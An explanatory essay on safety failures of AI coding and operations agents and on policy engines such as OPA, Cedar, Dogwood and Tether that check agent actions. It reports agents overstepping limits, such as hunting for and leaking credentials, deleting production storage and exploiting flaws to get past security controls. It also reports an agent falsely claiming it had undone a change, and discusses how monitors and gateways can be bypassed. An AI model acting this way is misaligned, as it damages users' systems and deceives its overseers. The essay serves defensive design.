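Individual cases come to light because they are dramatic. Al Hasan and Biswas tried to study failures more systematically by collecting 16,586 issues from GitHub, where many software projects keep their code and users file public bug reports. The issues concerned 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, which left 789. Three people then read these and removed feature requests, setup mistakes and ordinary bugs. They confirmed 547 safety failures, all from normal use rather than deliberate attacks.

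The readers labelled each failure by type and by consequence, and could give it several labels. They found:

- **system degradation** in 411 cases (75.1%)
- **data loss** in 170 (31.1%)
- **a security breach** in 101 (18.5%)

System degradation is a broad category, and many of the examples involve a developer's own files rather than a service with users. The readers rated 326 of the failures as high or critical in severity. The most common failure was breaking an explicit instruction (40.4%), followed by destructive operations (24.5%) and bypassing access controls (18.3%).

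Some individual reports closely resemble the incidents above. In one, a developer asked Claude Code to debug an authorisation error. The agent lacked access and, as at PocketOS, went looking for it. It searched the developer's machine, found credentials in a settings file and put them into a request, which exposed them in another company's logs. In another, a developer told the agent to add code to a live service without modifying anything already there. The agent changed a configuration file, the service failed to start, and the agent then reported that it had undone the change when it had not. An operations agent that checks its own repairs would be unsafe if it made a false report like this, so the check needs to read the system's actual state.

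Some of the damage built up slowly. One agent set up a $375-a-month database in Azure for 35 megabytes of data and duplicated several other services. The developer noticed six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived. Alerts about latency or errors would not have caught the problem, because everything was working.

The percentages are shares of reported safety failures, such as the 31.1% that involved data loss. Al Hasan and Biswas had no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they could not calculate how often agents fail, and the risk in any given session could be tiny. People are also more likely to report severe failures than mild ones, and companies may deal with theirs privately. Many of the reports concern Claude Code, which Al Hasan and Biswas attribute to its popularity and busy issue tracker.

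They acknowledge these limits, but their conclusions sometimes go beyond them. Over 65% of the failures occurred during bug fixing or setup and configuration, and they conclude that the risk of catastrophic failure rises directly with the agent's autonomy. That might well be true, since an agent that can't write to a system can't delete its data. But the figures can't establish it, because bug fixing and setup may be what people use coding agents for most.

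### Automation without a language model

Conventional automation can also cause severe outages, so going back to it would not remove the risk. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's automated systems, which involved no language model, disrupted its Northern Virginia region for about fourteen and a half hours.

The fault began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates a name into the numerical addresses of servers. DynamoDB has so many servers that software manages its DNS records automatically. InfoQ (2025) quotes AWS as tracing the outage to a "latent race condition" in that software. In a race condition, the result depends on which of several processes finishes first, so a fault can stay hidden for years until the timing triggers it.

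Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained the timing in a talk summarised in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Programs called enactors use a lock to take turns applying plans, which list the addresses that the DNS records should contain. That day, one or more of them waited unusually long for the lock, and three enactors came into conflict. DNS then returned no addresses for DynamoDB. In such a design, the combined result can be wrong even when each program follows its rules, because a program may check that its plan is current, wait for its turn, and apply the plan after it has gone out of date.

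The outage continued after AWS restored the database. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports DynamoDB errors from 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m., then connection errors on some network load balancers from 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. An agent that checked only whether DynamoDB was responding would have declared success at 2:40 a.m., nearly three hours before the load balancer errors began.

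The same kind of conflict could arise between two operations agents, or between an agent and a Kubernetes controller. For example, if an agent removes some payment pods while a controller is set to maintain six, the controller will replace them. The agent may conclude that its action failed and try something more drastic.

### Six failure modes

Six failure modes cover most of these cases. An incident can involve several at once.

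| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | The agent applies a repair that does not address the cause | PocketOS: deleting storage to fix a credential mismatch |
| Wrong target | The action reaches a different system, or more systems, than intended | PocketOS: production storage during a staging task |
| Irreversible step | Nobody can undo the action, or not quickly | DataTalks.Club: `terraform destroy` |
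| Excess credentials | The agent can do far more than its task needs | Cost Explorer: an engineer's overly broad permissions |
| Feedback loop | Automated actions trigger, amplify or undo one another | DynamoDB: conflicting enactors |
| Shared false assumption | The agent and the people or checks around it rely on the same mistaken belief | PocketOS: both Crane and the agent took the token's reach to be narrower than it was |

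PocketOS appears three times, and it could also have appeared under irreversible steps and excess credentials. Serious incidents typically involve several failures, but it is encouraging that removing one can be enough to prevent serious harm. If the token had been limited to staging, PocketOS would have lost only a test volume to the agent's bad diagnosis. If deletions had been delayed by 48 hours, Crane could have cancelled this one. Neither measure requires a better model, which is the main reason for restricting agents to predefined and reversible actions.

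A feedback loop is harder to stop with a limit on single actions, because each action may be acceptable by itself. In one of the reports that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, an agent responded to a process using just over four processor cores (401% of one core's capacity) by starting more background servers. Starting a server is normally harmless, but in this case it added load to a machine that was already overloaded, much as the checkout service's retries did to the payment service.

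Shared false assumptions are probably the easiest problem to overlook, because they defeat checks that seem independent. One agent in the same sample relied on an eight-day-old project document, concluded that a working login system was broken, and proposed deleting it to build a new one. A human reviewer or a second agent relying on the same outdated document might have agreed, so a person or program has to check the live system.

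### Should agents respond first?

In *On-Call is Now Theatre*, the developer Boris Tane argues that agents should take over as first responders. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) describes his proposal, in which an agent would receive every alert, investigate it and fix what it can. The agent would page a person only for something genuinely new, with the evidence already gathered. Tane has founded a company on this idea, though he doubts that most teams will adopt it.

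The case for letting agents act without review is easy to see at night. An on-call engineer has to wake up, find a laptop and work out what the alert means, possibly for the third time that night, while an agent can start querying telemetry within seconds and does not tire. Many alerts are routine, and waking an engineer to approve the same restart again leaves them more tired for the incident that needs them. People cause outages too, so agents should be compared with real engineers on call rather than ideal ones.

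Lorin Hochstein, who writes about reliability and complex systems, accepts that agents will handle many incidents successfully, but he objects because of the rare incident they can't handle. He regards an agent on call as a controller, like an autopilot, that acts to keep a system healthy. Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics (the study of control), holds that a controller must be more complex if it has to deal with more kinds of situation. A language-model agent is complex enough to attempt almost anything, which makes it plausible to put one on call. But this complexity also makes the combined system harder for people to understand when something goes wrong. Hochstein cites the crash of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, to which the unexpected behaviour of automated controls contributed.

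In August 2026, Hochstein predicted an incident in which agents would try a repair and make matters worse, perhaps several times, before a person joined in. That person would face the original fault, which was too difficult for the agents, along with the effects of everything they had tried. The agents might still be making changes, so engineers could end up fighting them for control.

Hochstein also doubts that better models will solve the problem. He cites a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents pursuing their goals used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security controls. A human colleague who did that to finish a task would seem unreasonable. Hochstein thinks more capable agents will be harder to predict, because their behaviour will grow more complex without becoming more human. This is a conjecture.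 A better model may make fewer ordinary mistakes, but an agent that is good at getting round obstacles will also be good at finding an access token someone left on disk.

Whether Tane or Hochstein is right depends largely on whether an agent can recognise an incident it can't handle. Tane's scheme works if the agent pages someone before it does harm, but Hochstein's scenario starts with an agent that fails to do so. The evidence so far favours Hochstein on this point. Agents in SREGym and SRE-Marathon often continued with a wrong diagnosis or remedy. Al Hasan and Biswas also found agents modifying the environment or claiming success when they could have stopped and asked, although these findings come from bug reports, which people have little reason to file about an agent that stopped properly.

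Even so, Hochstein's argument does not show that agents would make services less reliable overall. Suppose an agent saves 20 minutes on each of 50 incidents a year, or nearly 17 hours. It could cause one extra outage as long as AWS's and still slightly reduce the total hours of disruption. But it would do much more harm than good if the 50 incidents each slowed down one small service and the long outage took down everything. The net effect therefore depends heavily on how large a failure the agent's permissions allow. A team could reasonably accept Tane's proposal for restarting one stateless service (one that keeps no data of its own) and reject it for the database that every other service needs.

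## How does a policy engine decide whether an action may run?

Suppose a team wants its agent to restart a stateless service but never touch the database. The team could write this rule in the agent's prompt, the text the model receives with its task. The prompt affects how likely the model is to choose an action, but it cannot block an action the model has chosen. PocketOS put its safety rules in the prompt, and the agent deleted the storage anyway.

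A policy engine checks the action after the model has chosen it. It is an ordinary program that returns the same answer whenever the request, the rules and the stored data are the same. The rules are also outside the text the model reads. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) points out that an attacker therefore can't override the engine's rules by tricking the model.

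Prompts are still useful. An instruction to protect customer data may steer the model away from a harmful action that nobody thought to write a rule about. An agent whose prompt states its limits also wastes less time proposing actions that the engine will reject.

### From proposal to decision

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used open-source policy engine. Engineers write its rules in a language called Rego and keep them in files that they can test and version like any other program, a practice known as policy-as-code. OPA evaluates these rules against whatever data it receives. It has no built-in knowledge of payments or rollbacks and, despite its name, is not an AI agent.

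A check has four steps:

1. The agent calls a tool, for example to roll back a release.
2. An enforcement point, a component between the agent and the tool, holds the call. It describes the call in JSON, a text format made of named fields and values, and sends this description to OPA as the input.
3. OPA evaluates its Rego rules against the input and against stored data, such as a list of services and their limits. It returns a decision.
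4. The enforcement point forwards the call, refuses it, or holds it until a person has answered.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) decides whether an action is allowed, but other software must enforce the decision. The OPA project describes this separation as the point of the design, because it lets many different programs use the same engine. It also means that a correct "deny" won't stop an action if the enforcement point ignores it or the agent can reach the tool by another route.

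The enforcement point also has to give OPA accurate facts. Suppose a rule requires a passed dry run, a simulated execution that shows what an action would change without changing it. OPA can't check whether the dry run took place, so if the agent supplies the result, a false report can satisfy the rule. The enforcement point should get the result from the system that performed the dry run, and calculate the number of pods affected from the actual command.

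### A policy for the payment service

Take the payment service with the endless cache, and suppose it runs as six replicas (identical copies), each in its own pod. The team is willing to let the agent go back one release if a dry run has passed, or restart up to two pods at a time. A person must agree to any other rollback or restart. The agent may never delete storage. The team stores two facts in OPA:

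```json
{
  "forbidden": ["delete_volume", "delete_namespace"],
  "max_pods": {"payment": 2}
}
```

This is the whole policy:

```rego
package remediation

default decision := "deny"

decision := "deny" if {            # forbidden action
    input.action in data.forbidden
} else := "allow" if {             # small rollback
    input.action == "rollback"
    input.releases_back == 1
    input.dry_run == "passed"
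    input.pods_at_once <= data.max_pods[input.service]
} else := "allow" if {             # small restart
    input.action == "restart"
    input.pods_at_once <= data.max_pods[input.service]
} else := "ask" if {               # other rollback or restart
    input.action in {"rollback", "restart"}
    data.max_pods[input.service]
}
```

Here `input` is the request and `data` is what the team has stored. A block applies only if every line inside its braces holds. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that OPA tries blocks joined by `else` in order and stops at the first one that applies. If none applies, the decision is the default, "deny". The expression `data.max_pods[input.service]` looks up the limit for the service, which is 2 for payments. In the last block, this expression stands alone and requires only that a limit exists, so OPA denies a restart of a service that the team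 has not listed.

For the rollback, the enforcement point sends this to OPA at the address `/v1/data/remediation/decision`:

```json
{
  "input": {
    "action": "rollback",
    "service": "payment",
    "releases_back": 1,
    "dry_run": "passed",
    "pods_at_once": 1
  }
}
```

`pods_at_once` is 1 because this rollback replaces the pods one at a time. The table shows the input fields for all three requests and what happens at each block.

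| | Roll back one release | Restart every replica at once | Delete the storage volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| `action` | "rollback" | "restart" | "delete_volume" |
| `service` | "payment" | "payment" | "payment" |
| `releases_back` | 1 | absent | absent |
| `dry_run` | "passed" | absent | absent |
| `pods_at_once` | 1 | 6 | absent |
| Forbidden action | no | no | **yes** |
| Small rollback | **yes** | no | not reached |
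| Small restart | not reached | no | not reached |
| Other rollback or restart | not reached | **yes** | not reached |
| Decision | allow | ask | deny |

The rollback is not on the forbidden list, and it meets all four conditions of the next block: it is a rollback, it goes back one release, its dry run passed, and it affects one pod at a time, within the limit of two. OPA therefore returns "allow" and does not evaluate any later blocks.

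The restart is not forbidden either. It fails the first condition for a small rollback, and it fails the small-restart block because six is more than two. It satisfies the last block because it is a restart and the payment service has a limit, so OPA returns "ask". OPA can return any structured data, and "ask" has no special meaning to it, so the enforcement point has to create the approval gate by holding the call until a person has answered.

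The deletion matches the forbidden list. The list is redundant here, because no other block mentions deletions and the default would deny them too, but it protects the team from its own later edits. If somebody adds a broad permission below it, such as one for every action on a test service, OPA will still deny the deletion.

The policy also wouldn't stop the agent from restarting two pods, then two more, and so on, because OPA evaluates each request separately.

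### Missing fields and conflicting rules

In Rego, a condition that refers to a missing field is undefined rather than true or false, and a block with an undefined condition does not apply. If the rollback request had no `dry_run` field, the small-rollback block would not apply and OPA would return "ask". Missing information makes this policy more cautious because its permissions list everything that must be present.

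The same behaviour is dangerous in a rule that forbids something. *RegoMender* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Kubernetes rule that should reject any pod without three required labels. The rule first reads the pod's list of labels, then checks which ones are missing. If the pod has no list of labels at all, the first step is undefined and the rule never rejects it, even though it would reject a pod with two of the three labels. The repaired version substitutes an empty list when the pod has none.

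Errors inside Rego's built-in functions have a similar effect. By default, a function given input it can't process, such as a badly formatted access token, produces an undefined result, and evaluation continues. OPA has a strict setting that stops evaluation with an error instead.

The default line matters for the same reason. Without it, a request that matched no block would have no decision. According to Open Policy Agent's *Integrating OPA*, OPA then responds with HTTP status 200, the code for success, and an empty object. An enforcement point would run the action if it treated every 200 as permission or blocked only on the word "deny". The safe test is to run the action only if the result is exactly "allow".

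Default deny is not the only cautious choice. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a decision layer for agents that sends unknown actions to a person. Its decision *D* on an action *x* is:

- *D*(*x*) = **deny** if any matching rule has the outcome deny
- otherwise, *D*(*x*) = **review** if a matching rule requires review, required evidence is missing, or no rule matches
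- otherwise, *D*(*x*) = **allow**

Evidence here means a document of a specified type, such as an approved change record, and even ten documents of other types can't replace it. On 60,000 synthetic cases, the layer was 98.9% accurate and never allowed an action that it should have stopped. The developers wrote both the layer and the cases, so the result mainly shows that the logic works as designed. In a separate test, two people independently labelled 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulations and agreed on every one. The rule-based systems were more conservative than these people, and a language model, Gemma 4 31B, came closer to their judgements.

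Sending an operations agent's unknown actions to review lets an engineer accept a good repair that nobody planned for. But it also gives the on-call engineer the least familiar proposals, possibly at three in the morning. I expect most teams would be better off denying unknown actions by default at first, then adding an action to the "ask" block once they understand it.

Rules can also contradict each other. A restart of one pod satisfies both the small-restart block and the last block. The `else` chain settles this by stopping at the first match. If the team had written the blocks as separate rules, OPA would have produced two values for `decision`, "allow" and "ask", and returned an error. An error is better than silently picking one value, as long as the enforcement point does not treat the error as permission.

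One drawback of the chain is that its order matters. If somebody moved the last block above the small-restart block, every restart would need approval. OPA's documentation recommends using `else` sparingly. In its introductory example, each rule instead adds an entry to a set of violations, and a final rule allows the request only if the set is empty. Several teams can add rules without worrying about their order, and an entry can include a message explaining the refusal.

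Some mistakes in a rule produce no error and no missing value. The documentation warns about a rule meant to check that no application is a bitcoin miner. If the rule is written in the obvious way, with "not equal to", it holds whenever at least one application is not a miner. A team could make the same mistake when checking that all the pods in a request belong to a test system. The keyword `every` expresses this correctly, but the check then also passes for an empty list, which the enforcement point might send if it fails to work out which pods a command affects.

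### When the engine does not answer

The engine can crash, time out or become unreachable. The enforcement point must therefore be set in advance to either let the action through (fail open) or block it (fail closed) when OPA cannot return a decision.

Gatekeeper, which applies OPA policies to Kubernetes, fails open by default. During admission control, the stage at which Kubernetes checks a requested change before accepting it, Kubernetes sends the request to Gatekeeper and waits for an answer, for three seconds in the sample configuration. Gatekeeper's *Customizing Admission Behavior* explains that if no answer comes, the default setting, `Ignore`, lets the request proceed unchecked. The developers chose this default because they can't know how reliably Gatekeeper will run in each customer's cluster.

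Gatekeeper also audits the cluster, so it can find a forbidden object that was added while Gatekeeper was down. Audits don't help with deletions, which leave nothing to inspect. The default configuration checks only requests that create or update something, so it misses an agent's deletions, which are the hardest mistakes to undo. A team that writes a rule against deleting storage must add `DELETE` to the list of checked operations, or Gatekeeper will never receive the request.

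Failing closed has its own risks. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* describes a deadlock in which someone deletes every node in a cluster. Gatekeeper runs on those nodes, so it stops too. Kubernetes then can't add a new node without Gatekeeper's approval, and Gatekeeper can't start without a node. An engineer can break the deadlock by deleting the configuration that tells Kubernetes to consult Gatekeeper, since Kubernetes exempts such configurations from admission checks. Deleting that configuration also bypasses the policy, so the agent's account should not have permission to do it.

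The case for failing closed is stronger at an enforcement point that handles only the agent's calls. If it blocks everything for ten minutes, the agent can't make repairs, but engineers and Kubernetes controllers can. Mondl and colleagues chose to fail closed in their own system, accepting lower availability for safety. The agent may be trying to repair the same outage that disabled the engine, so engineers still need a way to make repairs that does not depend on the engine.

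An engine may also be running without its policies. Open Policy Agent's *REST API Reference* describes a health check that can confirm whether OPA has activated its policy files after starting. Until then, a request for the `remediation` decision would get the empty response with status 200. The check covers only the first activation, so an OPA server that later fails to download an update can still pass it while applying old rules.

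### Four places for the check

The same rule can sit at several points between the agent and the resource, and each gives it different information.

| Place | What the check can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | The agent's identity, the tool, its parameters, and any incident details that the gateway adds | Calls that bypass the gateway, and what a tool does once it has started |
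| Kubernetes admission control | Objects that anyone tries to create or change in the cluster, and deletions if the team includes them | The incident behind the request, and resources outside the cluster |
| Infrastructure plan | Everything that one run of a tool such as Terraform would create, change or destroy | Changes by other routes, and changes to the system after the tool made the plan |
| The cloud's own permissions | Each call to the provider and the account that made it | Whether a dry run passed, or whether the change makes sense for the incident |

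A tool gateway is the natural place for the payment policy because it receives "restart all six replicas" as one call and can hold it until an engineer answers. At admission control, the same restart may arrive as six separate pod deletions, none of which looks unusual. Admission control is still useful because it also checks commands that an agent sends directly to Kubernetes, bypassing the gateway.

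The plan is the best place to catch a harmless-looking change with drastic consequences. Yang and colleagues' example, switching a virtual machine from "standard" to "spot", would appear there as one machine destroyed and another created. A limit on deletions per plan could have stopped the `terraform destroy` that wiped out DataTalks.Club's infrastructure. These checks work only if the agent cannot run Terraform outside the step that checks the plan.

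Cloud permissions are the hardest to bypass because the provider applies them to every call, whichever program sends it. But they also use the least information, and they can't normally hold a call for an engineer's approval. At PocketOS, a gateway in front of the agent's tools would not have intercepted the deletion request, because it went directly to Railway. Railway checked the request's permissions, but the token allowed the deletion.

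These checks therefore work best together. The agent's account should have only the permissions its allowed repairs need, and the gateway should hold the credentials so that the agent has none to use elsewhere. The payment policy can then make finer distinctions among the actions those permissions allow.

### Cedar and the AWS gateway

Cedar is a policy language that AWS developed and released as open source. It is narrower than Rego. Every Cedar policy either permits or forbids something, and specifies who is acting, what the action is, which resource it affects and under what conditions. Part of the payment policy would look like this:

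```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"ops-agent",
  action == Action::"rollback",
  resource == Service::"payment"
)
when { context.releases_back == 1 && context.dry_run == "passed" };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"delete_volume",
  resource
);
```

Cedar denies a request if no permit policy matches it, or if any forbid policy does, even when a permit also matches. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* notes that the order of the policies makes no difference. Cedar therefore gives a team default deny and a fixed rule for conflicts, both of which the team would have to write itself in Rego.

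Cedar has no "ask" result, but a team can get the same effect by adding an approval field and permitting a large restart only when that field is true. When a request is refused, the enforcement point can evaluate it again with the field set to true. It is worth asking an engineer only if the result changes to allow. The volume deletion would still be denied, so an engineer's approval would make no difference.

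Cedar's narrowness is useful mainly because it allows formal analysis. Cedar policies have no loops and can't read files or use the network, so a program can check how they treat every possible request. Analysis can establish that Cedar would deny every request to delete a volume, whereas a test can only show that it denies a particular one. Mondl and colleagues use Cedar's tools to find conflicting rules and "vacuous" rules, which have no effect. Analysis can't show that the rules match what the team wanted, or that the facts in a request are true.

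Rego can return reasons as well as decisions, count items in nested lists and fetch information over the network. It suits infrastructure plans and Kubernetes objects, which are deeply nested. For a gateway with a fixed list of tools and a few parameters each, Cedar is probably the safer choice, because it offers fewer ways to write a rule that fails silently.

AWS applies Cedar to agents through AgentCore, its platform for building and running them. The policy feature became generally available on 3 March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway intercepts the agent's tool calls and evaluates each one before letting it through. Once a team attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every call by default, and the team writes permits for the calls it wants to allow. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a permit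 that lets only one user call a refund tool, and only for amounts below $500. A limit on pods per restart would have the same form. AWS says the model can't circumvent the gateway, but this is true only of calls that go through it.

Teams can also describe a policy in plain language and have AWS convert it to Cedar. Mondl and colleagues tested a similar conversion on an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. One language model wrote the Cedar rules, Cedar's tools checked them for errors, and other models judged whether they matched the original text. The researchers then replayed recorded runs of the agent through the Cedar policy. On ordinary tasks, the policy blocked at least 94% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

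Mondl and colleagues count this as good coverage, since earlier researchers had hand-coded only 23 of the 88 rules. But it also means that the agent could hardly have changed any records, even on ordinary tasks. Many of those tasks only involve looking something up, yet the policy blocked 30% to 58% of all ordinary runs, depending on which tools the agent had. Two of the most frequently triggered rules required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a change, and the recorded runs presumably had nobody to confirm it. The experiment did not measure how useful the agent remained. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off an overly strict policy, which would leave the agent with no limits.

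AWS has also connected Cedar to Guardrails, its service for detecting harmful content. According to Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Guardrails returns a score between 0 and 1, which the policy compares with a threshold. Although the comparison is exact, the policy is only as dependable as the detector that estimates the score. A ban on deleting volumes should therefore not depend on such a score.

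### Tests, versions and logs

Because the policy is code, the team can test it before using it. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* describes the command `opa test`, which runs every rule whose name starts with `test_`. A test supplies a made-up request and, if needed, made-up stored data.

A test that OPA denies `delete_volume` looks like the obvious place to start, but it would pass even if someone removed the forbidden-action block, because the default is also "deny". To test the block itself, the team can temporarily forbid something that the policy would otherwise allow:

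```rego
package remediation_test

import data.remediation

test_forbidden_list_wins if {
    remediation.decision == "deny"
        with input as {"action": "restart", "service": "payment", "pods_at_once": 1}
        with data.forbidden as ["restart"]
        with data.max_pods as {"payment": 2}
}
```

OPA can also report coverage, meaning which lines of the policy the tests exercised. By default, `opa test` succeeds if it finds no tests to run, so a misspelt name can look like a pass. The option `--fail-on-empty` prevents this.

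Zhang and colleagues collected 1,159 defects that developers had fixed in Rego policies on GitHub. The largest group, 348, were parsing errors, which OPA reports immediately. Another 196, or 17%, passed OPA's checks of the code and showed up only when a test failed. The true share of such hidden defects could be much higher, because the sample includes only defects that a check or test had detected. It would exclude, for example, a permission that was too broad and had no test.

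The language-model repair system fixed 77.9% of the defects well enough to pass the tests. That makes models useful for drafting policy changes, but a person should still review each change. An operations agent should never be able to edit the policy that limits it.

Teams usually distribute policies and stored data to OPA in bundles, which can carry a revision identifier. Before releasing a new revision, a team can replay old requests through it and list any whose decision changes. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison because a small edit can have effects that are hard to see in the text. For example, if a team raised the payment limit from two pods to six, the list would show that restarting every replica had gone from "ask" to "allow".

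The old requests can come from OPA's decision log. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* lists what each entry can contain, including the input, the result, the time, the bundle revision and an identifier for the decision. After an incident, engineers can see the exact request the enforcement point sent and the version of the rules OPA applied. This is much better evidence than an explanation the agent produces afterwards, such as the PocketOS "confession". Teams need to mask passwords and other secrets, because the log otherwise copies the whole input.

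The log can have gaps because OPA drops entries that arrive faster than a limit set by the team, and the team can also write rules that exclude some decisions. A request may therefore have taken place even if the log has no entry for it. Engineers also can't tell from an "allow" entry whether the action ran or worked. The enforcement point has to record the outcome separately, under the same decision identifier, so that engineers can match each permission with what happened to the service.

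## What does a policy engine miss?

A policy engine blocks whatever its rules forbid, as long as every request reaches it and is described accurately. This is valuable, but the agent can still do harm through actions the rules allow or by a route the engine doesn't cover, and the rules themselves may be wrong.

### A permitted action can be the wrong one

The payment policy lets the agent restart two payment pods without asking, whether or not anything is wrong with them. An agent that has misread an incident can therefore interrupt a healthy service, and OPA will return "allow". The policy layer in SRE-Marathon likewise let agents change services unrelated to the incident. Telemetry is also untrusted input, which can mislead an agent into proposing a harmful action that the rules allow.

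A team can respond by requiring evidence, for example by allowing a restart only if the service has an active alert. This would prevent many pointless restarts, but it could fail badly in the payment example. Suppose the alert fires on checkout because its calls to payments are timing out. The rule would then allow a restart of checkout, which is not at fault, and block the rollback of payments, which would fix the problem. If the team extends the rule to every service that checkout calls, it would allow the rollback, but also restarts of several healthy services. A rule like this can check that an action is plausible, but choosing the right action still requires a correct diagnosis.

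Some requirements can't become rules. AWS's guide to turning written policies into code, *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, gives the example of telling agents to "exercise sound professional judgment", which names no action or field that a program could check. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) examined recorded agent runs from two benchmarks of work on Linux servers. They concluded that no formal monitor could judge 28.2% of the runs in one and 22.1% in the other, because doing so required understanding the content. For example, an agent can plant a fault in a file it is allowed to edit without breaking any rule about files.

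### Small steps that add up

The payment policy allows any number of small restarts in a row, but operations teams often want to limit the total. DevPath's *using policies to restrict tools*, a course text, sets such limits for erasing disks, modelled on a case at Google. The system may erase only one satellite site per hour and five machines at a time, and it must pause for a minute after each five. The engine needs a record of past actions to enforce an hourly limit.

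Dogwood, which AWS released as open source in 2026, adds such a record to Cedar. Its rules can refer to the agent's earlier tool calls and their results. Adapted from AWS's examples, a limit of four payment pods in any hour would look like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"restart",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  exists (total: Long). (
    (sum n for (n: Long), (t: Timepoint). where (
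      formerly within 1h (
        AgentCore::Action::"restart"::request{
          input.service: context.input.service,
          input.pods: n
        } && tp(t)
      )
    )) == total && total > 4
  )
};
```

The rule adds up the pods in every restart request for the same service over the past hour, including the current request. Two requests for two pods each bring the total to four. A third such request would bring the total to six, so Dogwood denies it.

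Whether the rule counts `request` or `response` events matters when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) relays AWS's example of an agent that requests three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up `response` events, meaning completed transfers, all three go through because the total is still zero when the requests arrive. Adding up `request` events stops the third. Parallel restarts could get past a limit on completed restarts in the same way. But a rule that counts requests also counts refused ones, so an agent that keeps retrying a refused restart will keep itself locked out.

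The bigger weakness for operations is that the engine's history covers only one session. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the caller supplies the session's identifier and that each new session starts with an empty history. An operations agent might open a session for every alert, or two agents might work on one service in separate sessions, and a limit would then miss the actions taken in the other sessions. Changing a temporal rule also ends all open sessions, which prevents decisions based on a history that no longer matches the rules. However, an engineer who tightens a limit during an incident also resets the count. A team can avoid these problems by having its own gateway keep one count per service, across all agents and sessions, and include that count in each request.

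Policies that take earlier events into account also have drawbacks. According to InfoQ, Cedar's analysis tools do not work on temporal conditions, so a team that uses such conditions can no longer prove what its policy will do. The team also needs a reliable record of events, because a missing entry could make a forbidden action look acceptable.

### Following the data

A count doesn't help when the harm depends on what an earlier step did to some data. Tether, a research system from Google DeepMind, gives every file a label and carries the label along when the data moves. Its confidentiality labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. In simplified form, the main rules are:

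- after the agent reads file *r*: *T*′ = *T* ⊔ σ(*r*)
- after it copies *r* to *d*: σ′(*d*) = σ(*r*)
- it may upload *r* to an outside site only if *T* ⊔ σ(*r*) ⊑ Public

Here σ(*r*) is the label of file *r*, and *T* is the strictest label of anything the agent has read so far. The symbol ⊔ gives the stricter of two labels, and ⊑ means "no stricter than".

Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that uploads a harmless report to GitHub, which Tether allows. The agent then copies a company's sensitive inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. Tether refuses the second upload because the report now has the label Sensitive. The label follows every copy, even when the data passes through temporary files. A rule based on a history of events would have to specify in advance how many copies to look for.

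Tether's policy is written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and has seven properties proved to hold for sequences of any length. One is that Secret data never reaches an agent that starts with none. A policy can therefore have both memory and proofs, although Dogwood gives up one for the other. Tether does not yet count actions, so it would not stop the repeated restarts. A team worried about both leaks and repeated restarts would need to track Secret data and count actions.

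### A command that hides its effects

All these rules require information about what an action does. If an agent has a tool that runs any shell command, a gateway may receive only `python3 fix.py`. That command looks the same whether the script clears a temporary folder or deletes a customer's files.

Tether deals with this by first running the command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or connect to a server. A local proxy holds any outgoing network requests. Tether translates the record into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload, and checks them against the policy. It then applies the file changes to the real system or discards them. When the record is ambiguous, Tether uses the worst-case interpretation. For example, if a script reads one file and writes another,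 Tether treats the second as containing data from the first.

Sistla and colleagues replayed runs from the two benchmarks, some with a harmful side task and some without. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) reviews each command before it runs.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
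| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, even when it was given the policy. But Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could trace every action, which excludes runs with background jobs or database queries. The researchers also used a language model to refine the policy on benchmark runs, so the policy may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. In a separate test, they had another model try to defeat Tether on ten tasks. That model succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after the researchers fixed the gaps it found.

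Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, which a team might well want to stop. Another 17 involved broad searches. A command such as `grep -r` opens every file it searches, including secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having read secrets and blocks its later steps. This could be a serious nuisance in operations, where agents routinely search logs.

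A disposable copy is also less useful when the repair is a request to a cloud provider, because a copy of the local files can't show what the provider would do. Tether can block the request by destination. But nearly all cloud services use encrypted connections, and so far Tether can decrypt these only for the simulated services in its tests. If the policy allowed the provider's address, Tether would probably let through a request to delete a volume as well as a request for its status.

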